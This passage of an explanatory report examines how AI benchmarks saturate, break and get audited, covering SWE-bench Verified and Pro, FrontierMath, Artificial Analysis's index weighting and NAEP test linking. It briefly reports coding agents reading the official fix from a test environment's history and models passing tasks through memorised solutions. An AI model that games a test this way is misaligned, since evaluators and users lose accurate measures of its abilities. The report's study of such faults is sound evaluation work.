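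Changing needs and saturation are hard to separate here. Artificial Analysis called GPQA Diamond "exceptional" even while dropping it, and might have kept it if models had still found it hard. An earlier overhaul had removed three well-known tests, MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. The Decoder reports that the top score on the index fell from 73 to 50 with that change, though no model had become worse. Tests for agents do not necessarily last longer. The banking test that Artificial Analysis added that June was gone by version 4.3 of the index.

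### Is a saturated test still useful?

A test that no longer separates the best models can still show whether a new model has lost an old skill. Anthropic recommends reusing tests this way for agents. Once an agent passes nearly all the tasks in a test of new abilities, the test can "graduate" to a *regression suite*, a set of tasks that developers run repeatedly to check that nothing has broken.

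A saturated test is better at detecting a drop of a given size, because scores vary less near the top. On a test with 400 questions, a fall from 99% to 95% is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. A fall from 60% to 56% is only slightly larger than its standard error and could easily be chance. Leaving the test unchanged also helps, because a drop is easiest to interpret if nothing else has changed.

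Passing such a test may prove very little, though. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models on how well they identify what a user wants from a short request. On SNIPS, one of the tests used, 32 models scored above 80%. They included BLOOM-7B, which scored 91.4% on SNIPS but only 0.208 out of 1 overall. A company could sensibly reject a model for failing SNIPS, but approving one just because it passed would be a mistake.

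High scores can also hide other kinds of decay. A model that has memorised the answers can keep its high score after losing the skill, and Akhtar and colleagues list contamination as a known problem with MATH-500. Models may keep getting near-perfect scores on a hate-speech test while the insults people use change. In their June 2026 slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel call saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because it suggests that a question about a model's abilities is settled when it isn't.

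Somebody also has to keep running the test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500. Their developers may consider these tests too easy to be worth reporting, or may have left them out to save money or for strategic reasons. They may still run them privately. Unless they publish the results or someone else runs the tests, outsiders won't know whether a new model is worse at something older models could do.

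## Who decides that a public benchmark is wrong or finished?

Public benchmarks have no regulator and rarely have a rule for when they should end. An owner can correct a test or close its leaderboard, but anyone who has downloaded the questions can keep using them. In practice, a benchmark is finished when enough influential users stop quoting it. In 2026, OpenAI told other developers to stop relying on two coding benchmarks on which its own models competed. That year, Epoch AI corrected its own mathematics benchmark, and Artificial Analysis changed the mix of tests behind its ranking, which reordered the leading models.

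### OpenAI repairs SWE-bench, then abandons it

Researchers at Princeton University introduced SWE-bench in 2023, as Sawers (2026) recounts in *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*. It tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task is based on a problem reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write the change. The change is then graded with the project's own tests, which the model doesn't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others already passed and should still pass.

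The weakness of this grader is that programmers wrote the tests to check their own particular repair. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) gives the example of a report that a setting in a software library had no effect. A model could reasonably make the setting work, but the hidden test passed only if the code warned that the setting was being phased out, in the exact words the maintainers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see.

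OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people on each. It removed the 68.3% of tasks in which at least one reviewer saw a serious problem. From the rest it made a set of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI and the original researchers released in August 2024. GPT-4o, which had solved 16% of the original tasks, solved 33.2% of the new set. The new set had a smaller share of long tasks, which explains some of the rise. But GPT-4o also did better among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had mostly removed tasks that were impossible, not just hard.

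OpenAI credits Tao Lin, who was not one of the release's authors, with first pointing out many of the faults. The company had two reasons to act on them. It used SWE-bench to judge whether its models had reached the "medium" level of autonomy risk in its safety framework, so a test that understated their abilities was a safety problem. Higher scores are also good advertising. OpenAI published the developers' labels for every task they had reviewed, so outsiders could check whether a task had been removed unfairly without knowing which reason mattered more.

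By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than half a year earlier. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that they found material faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details of the original repair. One such test required a function called get_annotation, a name that the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task hadn't asked for. For example, one original repair had fixed three bugs and the task described only one, but the tests covered all three.

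The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the 138 tasks were not a random sample. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If those 82 were impossible and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best model was already within three or four points of that.

OpenAI's audit left out most of the tasks that models pass, so it could find tests that reject good solutions but was less likely to find tests that accept bad ones. METR examined this second kind of error in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code). It found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. METR adds that the AI agents, which dated from mid-2024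 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. Still, the tests in Verified evidently accepted many bad solutions as well as rejecting some good ones, and OpenAI's figures count only the wrongful rejections.

OpenAI's second complaint was contamination. Its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called edit_only, which the task didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 could see the official solution and had up to 15 turns to find out what the other model remembered. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and in the strongest cases another checked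 that GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away itself. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks or solutions. Gemini wrote out one official solution when given only the task's identifier.

This is strong evidence that all three models were trained on some of the tasks. It is much weaker evidence of how much this inflated their scores, because OpenAI showed only a few striking examples and didn't report how many tasks were contaminated for each model. OpenAI had anticipated the problem in 2024, when it wrote that models trained on internet text were likely to have these tasks in their training data.

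OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores on *SWE-bench Verified* and asked other developers to do the same, but it could not withdraw the benchmark for them. Epoch AI still has a page for the benchmark, which it labels "Flawed", and runs 484 of the 500 tasks.

### SWE-Bench Pro lasts five months

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, made by Scale AI, as a replacement. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from startups' private code, and Scale holds back the other 858. Scale drew the open-source tasks from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code. It also had people write out each task's requirements and check the tests. Bing Liu, Scale's head of research and one of Pro's authors, told Sawers that his team agreed with OpenAI's criticisms of Verified and had built Pro partly to address them. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to Pro, explaining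 in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that developers were already shifting to it.

The objections began the next day. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a writer who had used Anthropic's Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen tasks begged readers not to switch. A common fault was *low coverage*, meaning tests that hardly check what the task asks for. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should have been able to register with an invitation alone, without giving an email address. Both tests supplied an email address anyway, so a solution that still demanded one would have passed. In another task, the project's own test was already wrong when Scale collected it. The software had to report whether 3 was absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and the test expected "false" when the correct answer was "true".

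Other tests were *too strict*, meaning they rejected solutions that did what the task asked. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the library catalogue OpenLibrary. The instructions specified one space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

In May 2026 the startup Datacurve released a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, along with an audit of Pro that VentureBeat covered in *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random tasks and had an AI judge decide whether the solutions worked. It also found that Pro's test environment contained the project's full history, including the official fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up that fix in more than 12% of the runs reviewed, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5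 never did. Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding ranking in mid-June because models could cheat in this way.

OpenAI's own audit came last. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, investigated each flagged task several times, running the tests and reading the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and had to form their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

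| Auditor | Date in 2026 | Tasks from Pro | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer on LessWrong, with Claude | February | 100 at random | Lenient tests and padded lists of requirements were common |
| Datacurve, with an AI judge | May | 30 at random | The tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time |
| OpenAI, with Codex agents and a researcher | July | 286 flagged out of 731 | 200 broken (27.4% of the 731) |
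| OpenAI, with five engineers per task | July | The same 286 | 249 broken (34.1% of the 731) |

The auditors used different methods and had different interests, so their broad agreement that the benchmark was badly flawed is convincing. The exact share of faulty tasks is less certain, because OpenAI's engineers reviewed only tasks that a filter had flagged. Their review doesn't show how many faults the filter missed, or how often they would have judged an unflagged task faulty.

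The best score on the public tasks, which had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, was also a reason to doubt the benchmark. OpenAI's engineers considered 34.1% of the tasks broken. In 9.4% of the tasks, the main fault was low coverage, which makes a task easier to pass. In the other broken tasks, about 25% of the total, the main fault tends to make a correct solution fail. A programmer who failed all of those and solved everything else would score about 75%, so the best model was probably passing some tasks that an honest and correct solution would usually fail. It may have guessed the hidden requirements, reproduced the original code from its training data or looked the code up.

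### Did OpenAI drop the test because it was losing?

The Stack, in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, dates the retraction to 8 July 2026. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 the same day, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July. People online quickly connected the dates. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reports the accusation that OpenAI had treated Pro as an authority while it was winning and blamed the test as soon as Grok overtook GPT-5.5.

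The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI was reacting to Grok 4.5. Five engineers can't review 286 programming tasks overnight, so the audit must have begun well before Grok 4.5 came out, and other people had been reporting the same kinds of fault since February. A rival's good result may have affected when OpenAI chose to publish, but it can't have affected the faults themselves.

A better reason for suspicion is that OpenAI stood to gain regardless of what Grok did. In Artificial Analysis's coding ranking, Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. The Decoder reports that when DeepSWE replaced Pro, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76 and it overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. But if some rivals had been copying the official repairs and GPT-5.5 had not, its low position was partly an error, and even a justified correction was bound to help OpenAI.

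Outsiders could trust such a correction more easily if they could check it task by task. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings about Verified and Pro but not its labels for the individual tasks. This was less open than in 2024, when it released all of them. With the labels, Scale could have repaired or removed the broken tasks, and a rival could have checked whether the reviewers had been harder on tasks that OpenAI's own models failed. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark and an audit trail that lists what reviewers removed, which hidden requirements the tests assume and how the owner checked for leaks.

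Scale doesn't appear to have publicly addressed OpenAI's audit. In October 2026 its page for *SWE-Bench Pro* still described the benchmark as a rigorous and realistic test and did not mention the audit. A LessWrong commenter had audited the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and reported this to the project, but got no reply. Scale also has a commercial stake, since it sells evaluation services to the companies whose models it ranks.

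Yu Su, who teaches at Ohio State University, told Sawers in February that every benchmark has a shelf life and that this reflects the field's progress. That is fair for a test that models have outgrown, but it fits Pro badly. Although models improved a great deal on Pro, the double space in OpenLibrary and the backwards test had been there from the first day. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI's April launch notes for GPT-5.5 included a footnote about evidence that models had memorised parts of Pro, but the company kept recommending the benchmark for more than two months afterwards. In July it named no successor and called on others to have experienced developers write new tests from scratch.

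### Epoch AI corrects FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, that typically take a specialist several hours and in the hardest cases several days. Its owner, Epoch AI, announced the benchmark's faults itself and seems to have found them too. On 11 May 2026 it posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right and promised new scores once people had checked them.

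Epoch announced the correction before it knew how the scores would change, which made it hard to drop the matter quietly if the results turned out to be awkward. But it also meant that for a month, everyone who quoted a FrontierMath score was quoting a test that its owner had called seriously faulty.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* dates the new version to 12 June. The benchmark has a base set (Tiers 1 to 3) and a small set of exceptionally hard problems (Tier 4).

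| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Correcting an error in the answer key raises the score of a model that gave the right answer and lowers the score of a model that made the same mistake as the key. The effect on Tier 4 could be large. If every fault had made the recorded answer wrong, a mathematician who solved all 50 problems correctly would have scored 62% on version 1. Rankings could also change easily, because one problem is worth more than two points in a set this small, and models often differ by no more than that.

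Three months later, Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised set and solved the one problem in it that no AI had yet solved. Two of the 43 problems are public and don't count towards the score, so 97.6% means 40 out of 41. The best score had been about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. On version 1, the wrong answers would have kept a model this good well below the top score, and people might have concluded that research mathematics was still beyond it. Comparing scores from the two versions is a separate problem.

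Astra, the model that saturated Tier 4, belongs to OpenAI, which is awkward because OpenAI funds FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. But Astra missed only one of the 41 problems in Tier 4, so if any of them are outside OpenAI's subset, it must have solved all of those, or all but one. OpenAI's access therefore can't explain much of this score, though it may have affected earlier ones.

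Access to the problems matters more for who can object. Epoch has published 12 of the 338 problems, so a developer that suspects a wrong answer among the rest usually can't check. OpenAI can examine the problems it holds and could report errors that lower its own models' scores. Epoch's review limits this advantage because it covered all the tiers, not just the problems that somebody had complained about.

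SWE-bench's tasks were public, so they leaked into training data, but a stranger on a forum could also examine a hundred of them in detail. FrontierMath's secrecy protects it from memorisation, but it also means that about four in ten problems could be flawed and most people who relied on the scores would be unable to find out.

### Artificial Analysis changes the mix

A ranking can change even if every test in it is sound. Artificial Analysis combines about ten tests into its Intelligence Index and sets their weights. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 61 points and ranked below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The next day, Artificial Analysis switched to version 4.2 of the index, and Astra ranked second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The models had not changed, but the new version added the office-work test, whose questions are private, and raised the weight of private tests from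 20% to 40%, as 장 (2026) reports in *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*, a ZDNet Korea interview with Artificial Analysis co-founder George Cameron.

An invented example shows how much the weight alone can do. Model A is better on public tests and model B on private ones.

| Weight of private tests | Model A (90 public, 50 private) | Model B (80 public, 65 private) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82 | 77 |
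| 40% | 74 | 74 |
| 60% | 66 | 71 |

Cameron's defence is that Artificial Analysis applies the same tests to every model and never adjusts the method for a particular one. That rules out crude favouritism, but it doesn't make the choice of weights neutral, because the winner in the table changes between rows even though each row applies the same rule to both models. Artificial Analysis therefore needs a reason for its weights that doesn't depend on which model wins. One reasonable answer is that developers can train towards public questions. 장 mentions a US company, AfterQuery, that sells data and training methods for raising scores on particular benchmarks. If model A's 90 is partly due to such training, giving private tests more weight brings its total closer to its real ability.

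The revision came during an argument in South Korea. The government is running a competition among Korean teams to build a national AI model, and it used the Intelligence Index as part of the second-round assessment. Motif Technologies had the highest index score but did worse with the expert and user panels, and the government eliminated it. Some people in the industry took this as proof that benchmark scores are a poor measure of whether a model is useful. Others replied that without benchmarks there would be no objective way to compare reasoning or the ability to carry out long tasks, and that the benchmarks should be improved. The word "benchmaxxing", which means tuning a model to do well on tests, also came up in the argument.

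Version 4.2 looked like a response to this complaint, but Cameron told ZDNet Korea that it was not a reaction to any particular event and that the company had been increasing the share of private tests for some time. His account is mostly consistent with the record, since private tests already made up a fifth of the index before September and the company had overhauled the index in June. The dispute may still have influenced the timing, because ZDNet Korea had published the company's first response to it on 14 August, three weeks before the change. Either way, the new version couldn't affect Motif in that round, which was already over.

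Artificial Analysis also had no power over the decision that hurt Motif. The government chose to use the index and decided how much weight to give it relative to the judgement of experts and users, so any grievance Motif had about the weighting was with the government. The same is true on a smaller scale when a company buys a model because of its ranking, since the company decides whether one number is enough.

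In October 2026, version 5 of the index moved most of the weight to private or held-out tests. This makes the index harder to game, but readers have to trust more test owners whose questions they can't see. One of the private tests is a coding test owned by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition designs its tests around whether a project's maintainers would accept a change, which is where METR found SWE-bench Verified to be weak. But Cognition also sells a product that competes with some of the agents people build on the models it tests.

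Cognition's latest revision of its benchmark shows no sign of favouring the company. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares six models on the old and new versions. SWE-2, which carries the name of Cognition's own series of coding models, came third on the old version with 50.0% and last on the new one with 23.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first. An owner that wanted to flatter its own model would be unlikely to publish that result. Most readers will have to judge the test on indirect evidence like this, because they can't inspect its private tasks.

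### Models that audit their own exams

People did the reviewing in 2024, but by 2026 AI models were doing much of the searching for faults in every large audit described here, and they were often related to the models under test. OpenAI used Codex agents to examine Pro, and GPT-5 was used to test what GPT-5.2 had memorized. The LessWrong writer, who had no access to 93 developers, used Claude to find the lenient tests and published the results a day after OpenAI's recommendation. Cheap audits let outsiders raise objections that only large companies could raise before, at least where the questions are public. OpenAI also argues that better models make faults easier to find, since they can read the code, the tests and the failed attempts for every task.

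In OpenAI's audit of Pro, the agents and the engineers agreed on the category of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most over low coverage, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in only 4.1%. Low coverage makes a test too easy, so models look better than they are. The agents probably named it less often because a test that is too strict produces failed attempts to investigate, whereas nothing visibly goes wrong when a test is too easy. An audit led by models may therefore correct the errors that lower models' scores more thoroughly than the errors that raise them.

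Having people confirm the errors a model flags doesn't fully remove the audit's bias if they review only the flagged questions. The same bias arises when a company looks for errors only in the questions its own model got wrong. If the model makes the same mistake as the answer key, it doesn't flag the question and is still marked correct, while a rival model that gives the true answer is still marked wrong. Reviewing some unflagged questions too, or using models from several companies, would catch some of these errors.

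Developers do so much of the auditing because they have the resources and need to know whether a failure lies in the model or in the test. OpenAI could pick out its 138 suspicious tasks because it had run o3 on the benchmark 64 times, and it could pay at least six engineers to read each one. An academic group that released a benchmark two years ago will rarely have the money for that. Developers have a stake in the result, which is a reason to want their labels published, but without their audits many of these faults would probably have remained.

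Companies have begun to quote scores on private benchmarks, which are even harder to check. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for the previous model. OpenAI gave no scores for other companies' models and did not describe how it built or checked the test. When a company tests its model on questions that only it can see, nobody else can find errors in them.

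## Can scores from the old version be compared with scores from the new one?

Two versions of a test are comparable only if something links them, such as shared questions, shared test-takers or stored answers. Without a link, nobody can tell whether a higher score on the corrected FrontierMath comes from a better model or a better answer key. Most methods for linking tests come from school testing, where problems in the largest American programme in 1986 showed how easily comparisons can fail.

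### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American schoolchildren since 1969. Its 1986 reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds had fallen so steeply since 1984 that its officials didn't believe them. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, gives their reasons. The scores of 13-year-olds looked normal, as did the results in other subjects, and no other test had shown a similar drop. The officials considered sampling, statistics, the types of question and even the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing, but none of these explained the fall.

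Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. But NAEP had changed parts of the testing process, and the effect of those changes couldn't be measured from existing data. NAEP therefore gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to students in 1988. If similar groups of students score differently on two versions in the same year, the difference must come from the test or from chance.

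Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that the declines probably arose because NAEP had asked the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. Haertel (2016) explains in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that the questions had moved to different places in the booklets and appeared next to different questions. Reading did seem to have declined slightly and then recovered by 1988, but the researchers could not fully explain this, and NAEP left the 1986 results out of its trend report.

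The National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) credits Albert Beaton with the rule "When measuring change, do not change the measure". The rule came out of a case where NAEP had kept the questions, so it also covers the conditions of the test. For an AI model, these include the prompt, the tools, the time limit and the number of attempts. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's large score increase on CORE-Bench came partly from a less restrictive setup.

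### A fixed test beside a changing one

NAEP couldn't follow the rule strictly forever, because some of what it tested would become outdated. Its first mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds, published in 1970, included calculating with a slide rule. Even before the anomaly, NAEP had begun to run two assessments. The long-term trend test kept the old methods, while the main test could change. Around 1990 the main test got new score scales and new *frameworks*, the documents that set out what to test.

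Even the trend test changes occasionally. In 2004 NAEP updated its reading passages, removed "I don't know" as an answer and stopped using tapes to pace students through the questions. It ran the old and new procedures side by side in what it calls a *bridge study*, and Haertel reports that the results differed by just a few points. When the difference in a bridge study is negligible, NAEP continues the trend line, and it can usually adjust for a larger one. NAEP stopped the science trend test, mainly because much of its content was badly out of date.

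| | Long-term trend test | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Ages 9 and 13 | Grades 4, 8 and 12 |
| Questions | Largely unchanged since the 1970s | New frameworks in reading and mathematics for 2026 |
| Format | Paper | Computer, now mostly on schools' own devices |
| Latest round | 2025, results published in June 2026 | 2026, reading and mathematics results due in early 2027 |
| Next round | 2033 | 2028 |

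In the latest trend results, 9-year-olds scored four points higher in both reading and mathematics than in 2022, while 13-year-olds' scores had not changed since 2023, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments Show Different Trends for 9 and 13-Year-Olds* (2026). The Board, which sets NAEP's policy, warns against comparing these scores directly with those from the main test.

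A fixed test is useful only while somebody pays to keep giving it, and the trend test is in a weaker position than these results suggest. The Trump administration cancelled the test for 17-year-olds in February 2025 (Schwartz, 2025, *Fewer Subjects, Students, Data Points*), although a 2002 law had called for continued testing at all three ages. The National Assessment Governing Board then cut the 2029 round. Its *Assessment Schedule* (2026) lists no trend test between 2028 and 2032, and the education news site K-12 Dive gives 2033 as the next date.

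In 2026 the main test introduced new frameworks, the use of schools' own devices and automated scoring in reading, all at the same time (Soldner and Muldoon, *What's on the Horizon for the 2026 Nation's Report Card*, 2026). Soldner and Muldoon promise a study to separate the effects of the devices and frameworks from real changes in what students can do, which is why the results won't arrive until 2027. In May, analysis of the bridge studies for the new devices was about to begin (National Assessment Governing Board, *Official Summary of Quarterly Governing Board Meeting*, 2026). Because the trend test won't return until 2033, the comparison with earlier years depends heavily on these studies.

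### Three ways to link two versions

*Linking* puts scores from different versions on one scale. One way to do this is to include some of the same items, called an *anchor set*, in both versions and compare performance on them. NAEP did this with questions it had kept secret.

Another way to compare the scores is to have the same test-takers take both versions. School testers usually give the versions to two similar groups, because a child who has just taken one may be tired or better prepared for the other. An AI model can start each question afresh, so the same model can take both versions.

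The third way is to keep the old models' answers and mark them again with the new grader. Suppose an old model scored 70% with the old grader and a new model scores 80% with the new grader. If the old model's stored answers score 76% with the new grader, the new model is better by four points, not ten.

The owner has to re-mark each model's answers, because a correction that is right for one model may be wrong for another. On Omni-MATH, the change of judge raised Gemini 3 Pro's score a great deal but did not raise Kimi K2 Thinking's. Adding the average change to every old score would have introduced new errors.

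What the owner needs to have stored depends on which part of the standard changed.

| Change | What is enough to compare old and new models |
|---|---|
| Different combining rule or threshold | The old marks on each item |
| Items removed | The old marks on the remaining items |
| Different grader or corrected answer key | The old answers |
| Items added or reworded | New runs of the old models, or an anchor set |

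After a change of weights like the one Artificial Analysis made, a ranking can be recalculated from the marks on the separate tests. Rescoring an agent's old answer may require the files it produced and a log of its actions. Even a complete log won't help if the new version gives the agent different tools, because the agent might have acted differently with them.

### What an anchor set can reveal

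An anchor set can also show how hard the new items are. The simplest method is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Wright and Bell (1981), in *Rasch Item Banking*, use it to build up a stock of test questions on a common scale. It gives the probability P that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. Turning the formula round gives the ability that a score implies:

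ability = difficulty + ln(P / (1 − P))

A model that scores 80% on items of difficulty 0 has an ability of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. On items of difficulty 1, the same model should score 1/(1 + exp(−0.39)), or about 60%, which is 20 points lower even though its ability hasn't changed.

In practice, nobody knows the difficulty of the new items in advance. Suppose last year's model scored 80% on the old version, whose items all have difficulty 0. The owner keeps 40 of those items as an anchor set and adds 60 new ones. This year's model scores 60% on the new items. How to interpret that score depends on how the model does on the anchor set.

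| Anchor score | Score on new items | Ability | Difficulty of new items | Compared with last year's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 1.39 | 0.98 | Equally able |
| 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 0 | Less able |
| 90% | 60% | 2.20 | 1.79 | More able |

The difficulty in the first row is 0.98 instead of 1 only because the example rounds the score to 60%.

Forty anchor items are too few to link the two versions precisely, though. The 95% margin of error on a score of 80% is about 12 points, so even the difference between the first and third rows could be chance. With 400 anchor items, the margin would be about four points.

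NAEP used a similar calculation to extend its mathematics scale back to 1972–73. It took the questions it had used in both 1972–73 and 1977–78, converted the percentages of correct answers to the same logarithmic scale, and fitted a line relating the two sets of results.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into a common scale, using models tested on several of them to compare their difficulty. If models that score 80% on one benchmark typically score 30% on another, the second is harder. A later model tested only on the harder benchmarks can still be placed on the scale. This matters because Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

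The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the Rasch formula with a *slope* for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A steep slope means scores rise quickly as models improve. The next table shows two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The last row applies the formula to a model at 174, the record that Epoch AI reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in its *Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026.

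| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

ARC-AGI is the better of the two at separating models near 145 but can barely distinguish models near 174.

Epoch AI estimates every model's capability together with every benchmark's difficulty and slope. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a range that should contain its true value with 90% probability. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its capability.

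The index assumes that one general capability explains most of the differences between models. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. These correlations are high enough to make a single scale useful, but a model can still be much better at some things than others. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

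The error range covers only uncertainty within this statistical model, not the possibility that the model is wrong or that developers published only their best scores. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem of selective reporting in its *FAQ* and reduces it by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. An AI model's ECI can also change when other models' results are added, even if nobody has retested it, so an old ECI value and a new one may come from different versions of the scale.

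ECI scores rank models more reliably than they measure the gaps between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. The modelling assumptions determine the spacing between scores, so a steady rise in the index doesn't prove that capability is growing at a steady rate.

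This affects one of the most important uses of the index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress, which might happen if AI began to automate AI research. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch AI owns the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, Anthropic uses its own version with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic divides the recent rate of improvement by the earlier rate, and a ratio above 1 suggests an acceleration.

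A bad link between old and new benchmarks could make such an acceleration appear or hide a real one. Anthropic's internal data and Epoch AI's public data overlap so little that the two sets of ECI scores aren't directly comparable. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made its score more uncertain at the point where Anthropic wanted to measure the trend.

### When a link fails

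An anchor set fails if its items leak. Suppose the model in the Rasch example should score 80% on the anchor items, but scores 95% because it has seen the answers. Its estimated ability rises from 1.39 to 2.94. It still scores 60% on the new items, so their estimated difficulty rises from 0.98 to 2.54. The leak makes the new test look harder than it is and overstates the model's progress.

If only a few anchors leak, they will stand out because models suddenly do much better on them than on the rest. In 1994 NAEP found that three of its 195 trend items in reading no longer worked as they had before, and treated them as new items. This check won't work if the whole anchor set leaks at once, as it easily can when the questions are public.

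A test can also run out of secret anchor questions. NAEP originally published some questions after each assessment to show people what it was testing, and never reused them. The shrinking stock of old secret questions was one of the main reasons for NAEP's redesign in the 1980s. New questions can replace the old ones gradually, but Zwick and colleagues recommended using a new question to measure long-term trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

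The link between versions can also depend on which models the owner uses to calculate it, because models have uneven strengths. Suppose two models both score 80% on an anchor set of mathematics questions, but on new items about programming, one scores 40% and the other 70%. The first model's results imply a difficulty of 1.79 for the new items, and the second's imply 0.54. Averaging over many models reduces this problem, but the average may still be wrong for a new model with an unusual mix of skills. If the implied difficulties differ this much between models, the owner should report separate scores for mathematics and programming.

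If the new version measures a different skill, no statistical adjustment can make its scores comparable with the old ones. The adjustment will still produce a number, because models that are good at one skill are usually good at others. But that relationship may not last if developers start to concentrate on one of the skills.

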